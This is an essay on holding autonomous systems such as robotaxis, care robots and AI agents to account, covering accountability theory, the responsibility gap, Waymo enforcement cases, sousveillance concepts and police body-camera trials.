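# Accountability of autonomous systems through monitoring, surveillance and sousveillance

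## What it takes to hold an autonomous system to account

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts without a person deciding each step. A robotaxi drives passengers with nobody at the wheel. A care robot moves about a home or hospital ward, fetching things, reminding residents about medicine or checking for falls. An AI agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works through the steps itself, browsing websites, sending messages or changing files. An AI camera network uses software to pick out people, vehicles or events and send alerts without a guard watching the screens. Porter (2021) writes in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* that such machines act in the world "independently of direct human control".

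People are still involved when a system is autonomous. The operator is the company or public body that puts the system to work, and the developer, often a different company, is the one that built it. A robotaxi at a confusing junction can request remote assistance, which is advice from a human elsewhere, while it continues to drive itself. Staff may also monitor the system. Monitoring is repeated observation of a system or a person against some expectation, such as that a car keeps to its lane, and the term applies regardless of who has power over whom. Much monitoring relies on a log, a time-stamped record that a system makes of its own inputs, internal states and actions.

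When a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the police have no driver to question, and most of the information about the crash is in the company's logs or on a passerby's phone. Accountability for autonomous systems therefore depends heavily on who can observe and record them.

### Who has to answer

Researchers who study algorithmic systems commonly borrow their definition of accountability from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wrote about the officials and agencies of the European Union, and wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given body was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.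 These range from fines and criminal penalties to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Publishing information does not meet this standard, since nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. A voluntary briefing does not meet it either. For Bovens, the deciding factor is the possibility of sanctions. The actor must be exposed to them, even if none follow in a given case.

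Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, find that definitions of accountability from several disciplines share a core, which they call answerability, a term they take from Helen Nissenbaum. Answerability is the duty to give information about an action, to justify it, and then to put things right or accept punishment. In their sequence, transparency makes information available, intelligibility makes it understandable, and an explanation conveys it to a particular audience. Accountability comes last, but the other steps depend on it, because a company that loses nothing by staying opaque has little reason to disclose information.

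In Bovens's model the actor is a person or an organisation, even when a machine carries out the conduct. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues apply the model to algorithmic systems in *Accountability Capture* (2025), and they look for accounts from the organisations behind those systems. A robotaxi has no money to pay a fine and no permit of its own to lose. An AI agent can output an explanation of what it did, which may be useful evidence, but the explanation commits nobody until the company endorses it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if blame or punishment can affect them. Present machines lack that capacity, though the chapter leaves open whether later ones might have it. Holding a robotaxi to account therefore means holding its operator or developer to account for what it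 did.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anybody at a company can fairly be blamed for a machine's action that nobody there chose or could have predicted. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody always has that control. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and accepts responsibility by switching it on; if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is at fault. But a learning machine changes its own rules of action during use, in response to what it encounters, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour well enough to control it. Matthias concludes that, on our ordinary sense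 of justice, nobody is responsible for a growing class of machine actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that adjusts its own gait. It learns that galloping saves battery power, starts galloping around the apartment, and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. Matthias also notes that a mobile agent acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault long after it could have been stopped.

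The main reply is that somebody decided to deploy the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends this reply with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. On the chapter's view, causal involvement, a deliberate choice and knowledge of the risk are enough for responsibility, even without control at the moment of harm. Ignorance is no excuse if the person should have known the risk.

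Matthias anticipated part of this argument. He accepted that a maker of self-adjusting lifts might be at fault for selling them without proper warnings, but he separated this from responsibility for the particular lift that strands a particular passenger. In Matthias's view, known failure rates did not help, because a statistic cannot rule out any given error. The disagreement is over whether knowing what kind of accident may happen, but not when or where, is enough for responsibility. We think it is enough for the driver with epilepsy, and we see little reason to hold a company with thousands of cars and a file of earlier incidents to a gentler standard.

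The chapter concedes that the reply may leave a gap where nobody could have foreseen the harm. It also names the car's owner or occupant as the most obvious culprit, which suits a private car better than a robotaxi. A robotaxi's passenger has little or no say in how it drives, and the operator decided to deploy it.

Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section's effective date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and records help settle both questions. For example, if a system's logs show many near misses, it is much harder for a defendant to argue that a later collision was unforeseeable.

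### From an event to a consequence

Knowing which company must answer does not yet give a forum anything to ask it about. Between an incident and a remedy there are six steps:

1. The event leaves a trace, because a sensor, a camera or a witness registers it.
2. Somebody keeps the trace instead of deleting or overwriting it.
3. Someone outside the operator can get hold of it.
4. Someone can interpret it and work out what the system did, and preferably why.
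5. A forum questions the company and judges its conduct. The forum has to look at the right party, and not just at the worker nearest the machine, whom Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone.
6. A consequence follows, such as a fine, compensation, a restricted permit or a compulsory repair.

Observation supplies only the early steps of accountability. A camera records what the system does, and decent storage preserves the record. Footage from a bystander's phone is also in outside hands from the start. The remaining steps all depend on expertise, institutions and law.

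A traffic stop in San Bruno, California, shows that police can witness an autonomous car commit an offence and still be unable to ticket anyone for it. In September 2025, officers running a drink-driving operation saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and took photographs, but issued no citation because there was no driver to cite, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025). Newsday reported a police sergeant's explanation that officers could leave a parking ticket with the vehicle, but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. The officers instead telephoned the company about a "glitch" and hoped that it would reprogram the car.

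Waymo received more than 8,300 parking citations in San Francisco between January 2025 and July 2026, worth $957,008, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The company pays them through a city programme for vehicle fleets. A car turning across traffic in front of police is observed at least as closely as a badly parked one, but the law gave officers a way to charge the vehicle's owner only for the parking violation.

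California has since narrowed the difference. From 1 July 2026, officers can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks traffic law. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for priority review. The Teamsters union objected that the notice carries no fine, so a human driver still faces a penalty that the company avoids. Arizona and Texas let police cite the robotaxi, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*.

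The union's objection is partly fair, but the DMV has a stronger sanction than a traffic fine. On 10 November 2026 a video circulated of a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Three other Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. The next day the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo stressed that the construction-site incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It still took its cars off freeways in every other market, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California restriction stays until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

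All six steps worked in this case. The video was probably only part of the reason, since the DMV's stated reason was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. The San Bruno case had lacked an authority with power over the company's permit. Here the DMV had that power and acted within a day of the video appearing.

### The broken vase

In the Waymo cases it was fairly obvious what the car had done. Often it is less clear what a system did, and the fourth step, interpretation, becomes the hard one. In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) describe someone who puts a vase in the middle of a room, starts a cleaning robot, leaves for an hour and returns to find the vase broken. The robot is the natural suspect, but a cat may have come in through an open window, or there may have been an earthquake.

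A person who saw the vase fall might lie about it, willingly or under duress, and a video recording might have been altered. If a light earthquake knocked the vase over, the witness and the camera might both have missed it. An honest witness who saw the robot roll past just as the vase fell would then wrongly blame the robot.

The robot's own log lacks different information. It might show that a bumper was pressed at a certain moment, but that happens whenever the robot meets a wall. An expert could infer more from the timing. Wall contacts come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room and about 5 seconds apart when it turns in a corner, so a contact after 15 seconds suggests an obstacle in the middle of the floor. The obstacle was probably the vase, but it might have been the cat, which took fright and jumped into the vase. If the robot had stored its position every five seconds,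 an expert might have been able to tell which it was, but the designers may not have foreseen that anyone would need this information.

Kacianka and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of record, because an outside observer will often catch events that a log's designers did not anticipate. They also ask that records be sound (what they show did happen), complete (nothing that should be there is missing) and tamper-proof. But they accept that "We do not know" may sometimes be the best available answer.

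Finding the cause would still leave open who is responsible and who is liable. If the cat did it, perhaps the person who opened the window is responsible. If the robot did it, the owner may have ignored instructions not to use it in a room with fragile objects, or the manufacturer may have sold it for such rooms without giving it any way to detect a vase. An attacker may also have taken control of it, which raises the question of whether the manufacturer's security was up to standard. No one can answer these questions from footage of the room. Answering them requires the manual, the design documents and the security history, and in the end a court has to decide who pays.

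### Three sources of evidence

The evidence about an autonomous system comes from three places, and each tends to fail at a different step.

The system's own records are usually the most detailed, and may be the only ones that show what the software detected before it acted. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *from* a system, such as logs of what it did, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, test results and staff manuals. Someone investigating the vase would want both the bumper log, which is a record from the robot, and the robot's instructions, which are a record about it. Access is difficult because the operator or developer normally holds these records and also has the most to lose from what they contain.

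Outside observers are people or devices beyond the operator's control that record the system, such as a driver with a phone, a police officer, or a camera on a school bus. They do not need the operator's permission to share what they record. But they can record the system only from the outside, and only where they happen to be present.

The remaining source of evidence is the people whom a system watches or judges. Someone whom a camera network has wrongly flagged may be able to prove that they were elsewhere, which neither the network's logs nor a passer-by would show. These people often have the strongest reason to gather evidence but the least power to make anyone consider it. Some turn their own cameras on the organisations that watch them, which is known as sousveillance.

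## Surveillance, sousveillance and the other kinds of watching

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who has built and worn his own cameras since the 1970s, coined the word sousveillance from the French *sous*, "below", and *veiller*, "to watch". Surveillance is watching from above. The two are easy to tell apart when a shopper photographs a security guard, but less so when a police officer wears the camera or a company stores the shopper's pictures.

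### Cameras in the shops

*Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) describes five performances that Mann and his students staged in 2001 in a shopping district of a large Canadian city to find out how staff would react when customers recorded a shop that was recording them. The method came from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who deliberately broke unspoken social rules so that people's reactions would reveal the rules. Many large stores did not want customers to take pictures, although the three researchers had never seen a sign that said so.

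The first performance took place on the street, where a performer in a black flame-retardant suit wore a computer and a bright projector that threw live video of passers-by onto the pavement. Many people took the video for advertising because a web address ending in ".com" appeared with it, and few objected to seeing themselves in it. In the second performance, the video came from a hidden night-vision camera, which passers-by tried to find. Reactions became less playful when the performers took this equipment into malls and shops.

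For the third performance they added an ordinary camera, worn on the head, that clicked loudly and flashed every 19 seconds. Staff often objected, but they calmed down if the wearer seemed to have no choice. Performers explained that the device ran automatically, that screws held it to their heads, or that a contract obliged them to take pictures. One performer complained loudly to an imaginary boss over a headset that people seemed to mind having their pictures taken, and the objections stopped. Mann and colleagues put these reactions on a scale. A wearer who *will not* stop taking pictures provokes a confrontation. Staff stay neutral towards one who *may not* stop because of a contract, and they usually accept one who *cannot* stop.

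In the fourth performance, performers with hidden cameras asked staff about the dark domes on their ceilings, the kind that usually conceal surveillance cameras. One employee said the domes were temperature sensors, and the owner of a record store called them light fixtures. The performers then played the recordings back to staff on flat screens. In the fifth performance, they wore dark domes themselves and carried a glossy brochure that presented the domes as fashion products. In one version, a series of people entered the same establishment wearing larger and larger domes until somebody complained.

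The most useful observation for accountability is that the performers had a record but could not find anybody who accepted a duty to explain the shops' own cameras. Some managers pretended to be sales clerks and said that photography needed the manager's permission. Managers also attributed the cameras to head office, and head offices attributed them to their insurers. In Bovens's terms, the performers had no actor who would answer to them, and a performer in a shop is also a weak forum.

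Mann and colleagues concluded that people who run surveillance generally do not accept ordinary people recording them, and that objections were strongest in places with the most cameras, such as casinos and jewellery stores. They hoped sousveillance would restore a lost balance, but worried that universal recording might serve whoever already holds power by making data collection normal everywhere.

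This evidence is anecdotal. The paper doesn't report how many staff objected, the performers were the inventor and his students, and everything happened in one city. The three researchers wondered whether Canadians are more deferential than Americans. A stranger in a flame-retardant suit with a high-powered lamp is also alarming for reasons unrelated to recording. Mann (2004), in a later paper also called *Sousveillance*, reports that jewellers didn't object to a necklace containing a camera, even when told about it, and that many wanted to sell it. So the look of the equipment probably explains some of the hostility. The scale of excuses is more convincing because the camera and flash stayed the same and only the explanation changed.

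### Two meanings of "below"

Mann's TIME essay *Eye Am a Camera* distinguishes two senses in which a camera can be "below". In the physical sense, the camera is on a person at eye level instead of on a ceiling or a lamp post. In the hierarchical sense, ordinary people record the authorities. Many of the standard examples fit both senses, such as a passenger photographing a taxi driver or a citizen photographing police at the door. The most famous example, George Holliday's videotape of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, also fits both.

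But either sense can apply without the other. Mann's 2004 paper includes "personal sousveillance", the continuous recording of one's own life with a wearable camera. A parent who captures a baby's first steps this way is practising sousveillance in the physical sense, although the parent is the only authority in the room. A tenant who fixes a camera above the front door to record a bullying landlord is practising it only in the other sense, because the weaker party is recording the stronger, but with a camera high up on a building.

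The hierarchical sense matters more for accountability, because a forum needs evidence about the party with power, whatever height the camera is at. The physical sense mattered to Mann partly because he expected other differences to accompany it. In his comparison, surveillance recordings usually stay secret, while people often publish what their own cameras record. Passers-by can also talk to a person wearing a camera, but not to a camera on a lamp post. These were reasonable generalisations in 2004, though wearing a camera does not guarantee that either will hold.

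Ganascia, a French computer scientist, uses the hierarchical sense. He describes sousveillance as a regime in which the dominated permanently watch the powerful, and elsewhere puts the watchers "socially below those who are watched". One of his examples is the bystander video of the killing of Neda Agha-Soltan during the Iranian election protests of June 2009, which drew international attention. Ganascia then extends the idea to a whole society, the "Catopticon". It reverses the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which inspectors in a central tower can see every prisoner without being seen. The Catopticon has no tower, and everyone can watch and communicate with everyone else. This fits badly with his own definition, because nobody is watching from below if everyone is equal.

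### Words for other kinds of watching

Mann chose *veillance* as a term that does not depend on who has power. A passage reproduced in *Sousveillance as a Response to Surveillance* calls it the neutral form of watching. One example is a sensor that turns on a light when someone enters a room. Mann (2016), in *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, also counts listening and data collection as veillance.

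*Coveillance* is watching between equals, as when neighbours keep an eye on each other's houses. In the 2003 paper it is neither surveillance nor sousveillance, and it includes one large corporation monitoring another. In Mann's 2004 glossary it is a kind of sousveillance, and in his 2016 paper it is simply side-to-side watching. The 2003 definition is better, because when two neighbours film each other across a fence, neither is above or below the other.

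*Equiveillance* is a balance between surveillance and sousveillance. An example is a shop that films its customers, lets them film its staff, and gives both sides the same chance to use their recordings in a dispute. The balance has no obvious unit of measurement. Ten customers with phones do not balance ten ceiling cameras if the shop can search months of footage and each customer has only a few seconds.

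Most of Mann's other terms, including metaveillance (sensing other sensors), add little here. *McVeillance* is a useful exception because it describes surveillance combined with a ban on watching back. Mann's example is a restaurant that installs many security cameras but whose staff physically assault guests for photographing the menu. According to Mann, McDonald's employees assaulted him for wearing his computerised eyeglasses and claimed to be enforcing a privacy law that does not exist. He says that the glasses normally overwrote the images they captured, but that damage from the assault made them retain some.

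### What counts as surveillance

The most careful attack on the word sousveillance is Frej Klem Thomsen's *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance* (2019). Thomsen, a researcher at the Danish Institute of Human Rights, begins by defining surveillance of persons. An agent conducts surveillance of someone if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The agent observes the person, once or repeatedly.
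2. The observation is sufficiently extensive, or the agent intends it to be.
3. The agent intends the observation to obtain information about the person.
4. The observation is suitable for obtaining that information.

Observation includes tracking someone by GPS or mining their data, as well as looking and listening. It excludes interviews, in which the person or someone else tells the agent the information. To count as surveillance, the observation must also happen fairly close in time to what it reveals. A spy who reads the present German chancellor's letters is conducting surveillance, but a historian who reads Otto von Bismarck's letters is not.

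The second condition excludes a train passenger who glances at a stranger's scarf, though perhaps not one who checks the same stranger's clothes every day. Thomsen accepts that there is no exact threshold. The third condition excludes accidental discoveries, and the fourth excludes horoscopes and crystal balls. None of the conditions requires wrongdoing, so surveillance can be good or bad.

Thomsen deliberately leaves open what kind of agent is watching, so an institution, a CCTV network or an algorithm can qualify. Mann likewise counts sensing by a machine-learning algorithm as surveillance. The third condition is harder to apply, because a camera network has no intentions in the ordinary sense. We would look for the intention in the operator, which installed the network to find out about people. Surveillance can then take place even if no employee ever looks at the footage.

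### Six ways to set sousveillance apart

If sousveillance is something different, it should meet similar conditions plus at least one more. Thomsen tries six candidates and rejects them all.

Power is the obvious candidate. Clarke (2022), in *Responsible application of artificial intelligence to surveillance*, for instance, glosses sousveillance as watching "by the weak of the powerful". But one person may be richer than another while being physically weaker, less well informed or lower in status. It is also unclear how big the difference has to be, since hardly any two people are exactly equal. Thomsen's main objection, however, comes from three imagined cases:

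- *Tinker Tailor*: a lone Swedish agent tails several KGB officers through Moscow during the Cold War.
- *Paparazzi*: an immigrant with little money and few connections lies in wait where a rich Hollywood celebrity is on holiday, hoping to sell photographs to the tabloids.
- *Corp-Sec*: a small farmer installs cameras to guard against sabotage by agents of a huge farming conglomerate that wants to buy the farm.

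All three look like ordinary surveillance. Yet on any plausible view of power, at least one of the watchers, and probably more than one, is much weaker than the target. So the watcher being weaker is not enough to make surveillance something else.

To make the idea of power more exact, Mann and Mir Adnan Ali define surveillance as monitoring by an entity in a position of authority over the subject, and sousveillance as monitoring by an entity without such authority. They take authority to mean both the ability and the legitimacy to impose one's will. A commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, objects that many of the worst cases of surveillance involve people who impose their will illegitimately, and proposes dropping legitimacy from the definition. We agree, because under the original definition a secret police force with no right to rule would not be conducting surveillance.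 Authority then means the ability to impose one's will on the other person, which is narrower than being richer or more famous.

Being open rather than secret does not distinguish sousveillance from surveillance. Public CCTV is still surveillance when a sign announces it, and it makes no difference to *Corp-Sec* whether the farmer hides the cameras. In the original examples of sousveillance, Mann's performers used hidden cameras too.

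Control of the information does not distinguish sousveillance from surveillance either. The proposed distinction is that sousveillance makes its information public, while surveillance keeps it private. The photographer in *Paparazzi* wants as many people as possible to see the pictures, but is still conducting surveillance.

If sousveillance were defined by reciprocity, the target would have to be watching the observer as well. This definition is too broad, because it would include a variant of *Tinker Tailor* in which the KGB also monitors the Swedish agent, even though both sides are plainly spying. It is also too narrow, because a bystander who discreetly films police violently arresting an innocent person may not be under observation at all, yet supporters of the term regard this as a central example.

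Thomsen then considers whether the distinction is one of institutional status, with institutions conducting surveillance and private individuals conducting sousveillance. But a stalker who follows a victim, takes photographs and listens through the windows with a laser microphone is a private individual conducting surveillance. Other cases are borderline, such as a corner shop with a camera, or a chain of such shops.

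Moral goodness seems a poor way to distinguish sousveillance from surveillance. Thomsen imagines motorists who photograph mobile speed cameras and share the locations so that others can speed without getting caught. This resembles sousveillance, but it makes the roads more dangerous. Police surveillance of organised crime can prevent extortion and murder.

Thomsen tentatively concludes that scholars should stop using the word "sousveillance". They could instead say that citizens are conducting surveillance of a government or a corporation. Technical terms take some effort to understand, and Thomsen sees no benefit from this one that would justify it.

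### A name for a political practice

We think Thomsen shows that sousveillance is not a basic category of observation on a level with surveillance. The argument is weaker against using "sousveillance" to name a political practice. Thomsen assumes, as supporters of the word seem to, that nothing can be both surveillance and sousveillance. If we drop that assumption, *Corp-Sec* is no longer a counterexample. The farmer is conducting surveillance of the conglomerate's agents and is also a weaker party recording a stronger one that is pressuring it. Similarly, civil disobedience is a kind of law-breaking, as burglary is, but the term is still useful.

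Mann and colleagues described sousveillance as a political practice, and linked its confrontational style to the women's rights movement, the civil rights movement and radical environmentalism. The relevant power is then power over the person recording. That excludes *Paparazzi*, because a celebrity's money gives them no say over the photographer. It includes the motorists with their speed-camera photographs, which is acceptable because a political practice can be harmful.

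*Tinker Tailor* is harder to exclude, because the KGB could certainly arrest the Swedish agent. The best reason for excluding it is that the agent works for another state's intelligence service and is not there as one of the people the KGB controls. One could reasonably object that this adds a condition to save the definition. Still, most political terms have unclear edges, and this one at least separates the agent from a Muscovite who secretly photographs the secret police at work.

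Thomsen's substitute also has a flaw. A bystander who films an arrest for ten seconds may not observe the officers extensively enough to meet the second condition, so "surveillance of the police" could be inaccurate even by Thomsen's own standard. Such short clips are among the most important recordings people make of the authorities.

### Three hard cases

The police body camera is sousveillance in the physical sense, since a person wears it. In the United States, supporters promoted it as protection against police violence. *Police Bodycams as Equiveillance Tools* (Houwing and Ritsema van Eck, 2020) explains that the Dutch police had nearly the opposite aim. Citizens were publishing phone videos of police misconduct, and the police wanted to add the officer's point of view. They presented the camera as creating an equal playing field, which amounts to a claim of equiveillance.

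Houwing and Ritsema van Eck reject this claim for three reasons. The first is the viewpoint. A camera on an officer's chest shows the citizen's face but not the officer's, makes other people look larger, and produces shaky, hectic footage when the officer moves. When US police shot Alton Sterling in 2016, the body cameras made the scene look chaotic, but a security camera on a wall showed that he had not been aggressive.

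The second reason is that Dutch officers could choose whether to wear the camera and when to record. An officer could insult someone and then switch the camera on to film the reaction. The third is that citizens had difficulty getting access to the footage. They had a legal right to see it, but they often could not tell whether any existed, the procedure for requesting it was obscure, and the police decided what to keep beyond the standard four weeks.

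The body camera is therefore surveillance in the hierarchical sense. Houwing and Ritsema van Eck recommend fixed rules on when to record and a simple procedure for access. These would make the footage more useful to citizens, but they would not turn it into sousveillance, because the police would still be making the record. The officer can also be under surveillance, if a supervisor reviews the footage to check the officer's conduct.

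A doorbell camera can change category several times in a day. When it records a neighbour walking past, it is closest to coveillance. When a police officer behaves badly on the doorstep and the householder saves the video, that is sousveillance, even though the camera is on a building. If the police can search the footage from every resident's doorbell camera in the street for a particular person, that is surveillance.

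A householder who sends the police a single clip of a burglary is a less clear case. Thomsen's definition excludes information that another person communicates, so the householder looks more like a witness, and the police are not conducting surveillance just by accepting the clip. The householder resembles a witness less as the sharing becomes more routine and automatic.

Mann predicted that digital eyeglasses would end one-sided surveillance because customers would routinely record shops. Someone who films an aggressive security guard with such glasses is practising sousveillance in both senses. But if the recording goes to the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer also has a record of where the wearer went and whom the wearer met.

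Storage alone may not be surveillance. If the company holds encrypted copies that it cannot read, it is not trying to learn anything about anyone. If it analyses the recordings to build profiles of the wearer or of bystanders, it meets all four of Thomsen's conditions. The wearer's filming is still sousveillance of the guard, but the company is now using the same recording for surveillance of the wearer. The recording may also be poor evidence against the company. If a wearer films a dangerous fault in one of the company's own robots and keeps no other copy, the company holds the only record and has more reason than anyone else to lose it.

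### The working definitions

The same device can thus serve either kind of watching, so the definitions have to depend on who observes whom. From here on, surveillance means sustained observation of people to obtain information about them, typically by an organisation with power over them. Sousveillance means observation from lower in a hierarchy, where people record the organisations, officials or systems that have power over them, however briefly and with any camera. A system has power over someone when its operator acts on its output, as when an alert from an AI camera network brings a guard to the person it flagged. If that person films the cameras and the guard, that is sousveillance. A motorist whose dashcam happens to record a robotaxi running a red light is only an outside observer.

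## The argument for watching back, and whether it applies to machines

Supporters of sousveillance usually claim more than that a recording can help one person in one dispute. They expect that if enough people record the powerful, the powerful will have to answer for their conduct again. *Sousveillance as a Response to Surveillance* reproduces a passage in which Mann compares the result to earlier times, when a sheriff could watch the townspeople and they could watch the sheriff. The argument has three premises:

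1. Watching that runs in only one direction gives the watcher power over the watched.
2. People restrain themselves when they know that someone may be watching.
3. A record made from below can reach someone able to act on it.

If all three are true, widespread sousveillance should restore the accountability that one-sided surveillance removed.

The premise about power is central to David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* (1998), which imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one city the pictures go only to the police, while in the other, which Brin prefers, any resident can look through any camera, including the ones at police headquarters. Mann and Ali rely on the premise about restraint when they expect people who record each other to keep each other honest. Ganascia's Catopticon illustrates the third premise, because a recording made there does not have to pass through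 an official first.

Brin's remedy is to open the authorities' own cameras to the public, while Mann's is to add cameras that the public controls. Adding cameras helps little when the important information is inside the authority's own system.

### Two farmers and a recording

Ali and Mann gave sousveillance an economic justification in *The inevitability of the transition from a surveillance-society to a veillance-society* (2013). The legal philosopher John Danaher reconstructs their argument in the IEET commentary, using a story from David Hume. Two farmers grow corn that ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to harvest it before it rots. Once the first farmer has received help, he has no selfish reason to return it. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose part of their crop.

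Trust would solve the problem, and so would a court that enforces promises. Ali and Mann offer recording as a substitute for trust. If both farmers record their agreement, neither can deny it later, so cooperation becomes less risky and more common. Danaher points out that Ali and Mann do not explain how recording reduces the risk. The likely mechanism, which he supplies, is that a legal or social system punishes broken promises once it has proof. The economic argument therefore depends on the third premise, because a recording does not help a farmer who has nobody to show it to.

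Danaher's main objection is that some people want trust itself. An executive negotiating a merger might ask the other side to stop recording as a gesture of good faith, and abandon the deal if they refuse. Ali and Mann expect such cases to become rare as people get used to sousveillance, as train passengers have with CCTV. Danaher replies that this argument is circular. People will get used to sousveillance only if it becomes widespread. Ali and Mann expect it to become widespread because it is economically beneficial, but it is beneficial only if people are already willing to make deals while being recorded.

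The comparison with CCTV is also weak, because a railway does not ask each passenger to agree to its cameras, whereas a business partner can refuse the deal. Danaher concedes that sousveillance might still spread where one side has much more bargaining power. But the stronger side, which is rarely the customer or the employee, can usually decide whether anyone records.

### Power that remains after exposure

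Danaher explains the harm of surveillance through a republican theory of freedom. On this theory, people are unfree if someone could punish them at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master still has to flatter the master and avoid offending them. People under constant surveillance may censor themselves in the same way. Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier argue that AI surveillance will have this effect on whole societies, according to Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged–And It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026).

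This theory supports the premise about power but casts doubt on the remedy. A slave who films the master is still a slave, and Mann's sheriff could arrest people no matter how many of them were watching. *Sousveillant Cities and Media* calls for an app like "Vericop", which would identify officials who demand someone's identification. That would be useful, but even with equal knowledge, the citizen can only complain about an officer who has the power to detain them. Making their powers equal requires an institution that takes the complaint and can act on it.

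In the same essay, Mann and his co-authors propose a stronger measure. They want surveillance to count as spoliation, the legal term for destroying or withholding evidence, wherever people may not record in return. Organisations would have to open their data if they wanted to be able to use it against someone. A shop that banned customers' cameras could not rely on its own footage in a dispute with a customer. The rule would give shops a reason to permit sousveillance, but it would also exclude some accurate footage of theft.

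Another complaint is that people point their cameras at one another more often than at people in power. *Sousveillance Capitalism* (2022) makes this argument, though it credits phone footage with shaming police, soldiers and officials. Smart glasses could add to the problem. According to the University of Warwick's *1990s Smart Glasses*, the philosopher Henrik Kugelberg is interested in whether people will feel constantly watched once ordinary glasses can livestream and recognise faces.

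*Sousveillance Capitalism* does not count who films whom, but the claim is plausible. It means that the number of cameras in a society is a poor measure of how much watching from below takes place. Phones can still be useful for accountability, since a person who usually films friends can also film a police officer who misbehaves. But neighbours and strangers can also use sideways filming to shame people who have no power over anyone.

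Some good examples support the third premise. In 2017 a North Carolina police officer told an Uber driver that he could not record the police, and was demoted after the recording became public. The driver was a lawyer, so he was better placed than most people to insist on his rights. But even a confident witness usually depends on somebody else's equipment. The Society Pages, a sociology website, noted in 2011 that sousveillance by crowds relies on the same infrastructure as surveillance. A company that carries or hosts a video can also remove it.

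### The Washington body-camera trial

The best experimental evidence on whether recording restrains people comes from police body cameras. In the first randomised trial, researchers divided nearly 1,000 officer shifts over 12 months into shifts with cameras and shifts without. Cameras sharply reduced both the use of force and complaints, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Police Body Cameras* (2015). A weakness of assigning shifts instead of officers is that the same officer may work both kinds of shift and carry habits from one to the other.

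Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, avoided this by randomly assigning cameras to individual officers. The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC, introduced its cameras district by district between June 2015 and May 2016. The researchers grouped 2,224 officers by district or special unit and by background, then randomly chose officers within each group to receive cameras. This gave 1,189 officers with cameras and 1,035 without.

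The main analysis covered the 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts for 212 days after the cameras arrived in each district. Yokum and colleagues published their plan before they obtained the results, and two teams ran the analysis independently. According to the *Errata On Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019)*, officers with cameras uploaded about 663 videos a year on average, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers were following the assignment.

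The cameras made no detectable difference. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year (standard error 87), with a 95% confidence interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. There were 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers (standard error 41) and 128 fewer arrests for disorderly conduct (standard error 277), but neither difference was statistically significant. The effects were also small and insignificant within each of the seven districts.

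Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons why a real effect might not have appeared:

- *Officers without cameras worked beside officers who had them.* Both kinds of officer attended about a third of calls. But if the cameras had restrained everyone, force and complaints should have fallen across the department after the cameras arrived, and they did not.
- *Officers did not switch the cameras on.* On 98% of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video for each call that involved an officer with a camera.
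- *Civilians were already filming.* Phones and CCTV are so common in Washington that one more camera may have added nothing. Yokum and colleagues looked separately at force used at night, when other cameras see less, and again found no effect.

The night-time comparison is the weakest of these checks. It was not part of the original plan, and people can film under street lights.

Another difficulty is that the study relied on officers' own reports to measure force. An officer with a camera might report a shove that an officer without one would leave out, which could hide a real reduction in force. Yokum and colleagues accepted that they could not see unreported force, but thought it implausible that cameras had a large effect on it and almost none on reported force.

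### Later trials and reviews

The Washington result is fairly typical. Ariel and colleagues (2016), in *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, had already combined ten trials in several countries and found no average effect on force, but more assaults on officers who wore cameras. One explanation they have offered is that a self-conscious officer may hesitate and lose control of a situation.

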